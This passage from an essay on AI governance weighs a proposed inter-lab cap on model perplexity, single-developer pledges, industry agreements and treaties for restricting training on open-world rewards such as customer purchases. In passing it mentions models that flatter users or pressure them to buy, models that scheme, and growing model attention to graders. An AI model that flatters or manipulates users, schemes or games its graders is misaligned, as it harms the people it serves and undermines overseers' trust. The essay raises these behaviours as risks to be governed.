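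OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an agreement between laboratories at the end of November. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the laboratories would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text:

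perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. A model that assigns every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work with OpenAI. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

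A limit on perplexity mainly limits pre-training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks while barely changing how well it predicts ordinary text, so a laboratory that had reached the limit would put its spare computing power into reinforcement learning. The web shop's developer could train one copy of a model on unit tests and another on quarterly revenue, and the agreement would apply to both in the same way.

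An agreement of this kind could make open-world rewards more attractive. Laboratories could prevent this by combining the limit on prediction with a rule that the extra reinforcement learning must use closed tasks. They would then have to watch for the growing attention to graders that Højmark and colleagues found. Still, the exchange shows that two leading competitors are willing to discuss a common limit in public and to share some of the figures needed to set it.

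### A pledge by one developer

A single developer could probably keep a pledge that covered only open-world rewards, because on present evidence it would lose little by doing so. A developer that pledged to give up all outcome rewards would lose a standard stage of training, and would probably abandon the pledge by the time a competitor released its next model.

The competitive disadvantage of keeping the restriction could grow quickly. In 2023 Christiano guessed that training language-model agents end to end would improve their performance marginally at most, while another participant in the discussion expected a big improvement. Outcome training has since become central to the leading models. Live training over weeks or months might prove just as valuable, and a developer that pledges to keep the restriction without considering this possibility will look naive if it happens.

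The participant who expected lines to be crossed recommended that a commitment include a legitimate way to change it, though this makes it less binding. The shop agent's developer could promise not to train on purchases for two years, and to give customers six months' notice of any change to the policy, with its reasons. It could put the same terms into its contracts with shops, so that breaking them would cost it money as well as damage its reputation.

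One company's pledge to keep the restriction works best against models that flatter users or pressure them to buy. That company's customers benefit whatever its rivals do, and some may pay for that benefit. The pledge protects much less against scheming, because a rival's model could harm many people who are not the rival's customers.

### An agreement among laboratories

An industry-wide agreement can hold if the laboratories would notice a violation soon enough. Suppose a laboratory that secretly trains on purchases earns an extra g each month until the others find out after D months. They then abandon the agreement, and the violator loses b each month from then on, where b is the value it places on the others' restraint. If it counts each month's profit at a fraction δ of the month before, it does better by keeping the agreement whenever

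g / b ≤ δᴰ / (1 − δᴰ).

With δ at 0.98 and a three-month delay, the agreement holds as long as cheating brings in no more than 16 times as much each month as the others' restraint is worth. With a two-year delay, the interval between audits under California's SB 1119, that limit falls to 1.6 times. If a laboratory doesn't care what the others do, b is zero and no inspection schedule will keep it in the agreement without an outside penalty.

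An agreement would also have to include companies that train models built by others. If only the makers of the largest models signed, it could leave out companies such as Cursor, which built Composer 2 on another developer's open model and trains on its own customers' reactions. Makers of closed models could forbid such training in their terms of service, but the maker of an open model has little control once people have downloaded it.

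Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to limit how they improve their products may look like a cartel. A government could solve this by approving the agreement or turning it into law. Passing a law is easier when the largest companies already follow the rule and officials can see that it works.

### A treaty

A treaty would require governments to believe that the danger falls on their own citizens and to be satisfied with the growth that permitted AI brings. Cohen's examples make both conditions look achievable. Compliance would be harder to verify than with nuclear weapons, because inspectors can measure uranium and look for enrichment plants, whereas a data centre looks the same whichever reward its computers are calculating.

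Open-world rewards require real people, which is difficult to hide. To train on millions of shoppers' purchases, for example, a company needs millions of shoppers. The largest markets could refuse entry to any AI product whose developer won't let inspectors see its training records. A company in a small country that refused would then lose its foreign sales and most of the customer data that made breaking the restriction worthwhile.

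This would have less effect on a country with hundreds of millions of domestic users, or on a government that secretly trained a model on the results of its own operations. Other countries might tolerate such a programme if the extra rewards gave it only a small advantage. But nobody has published a measurement of how much months of open-world training would improve a frontier model's general ability.
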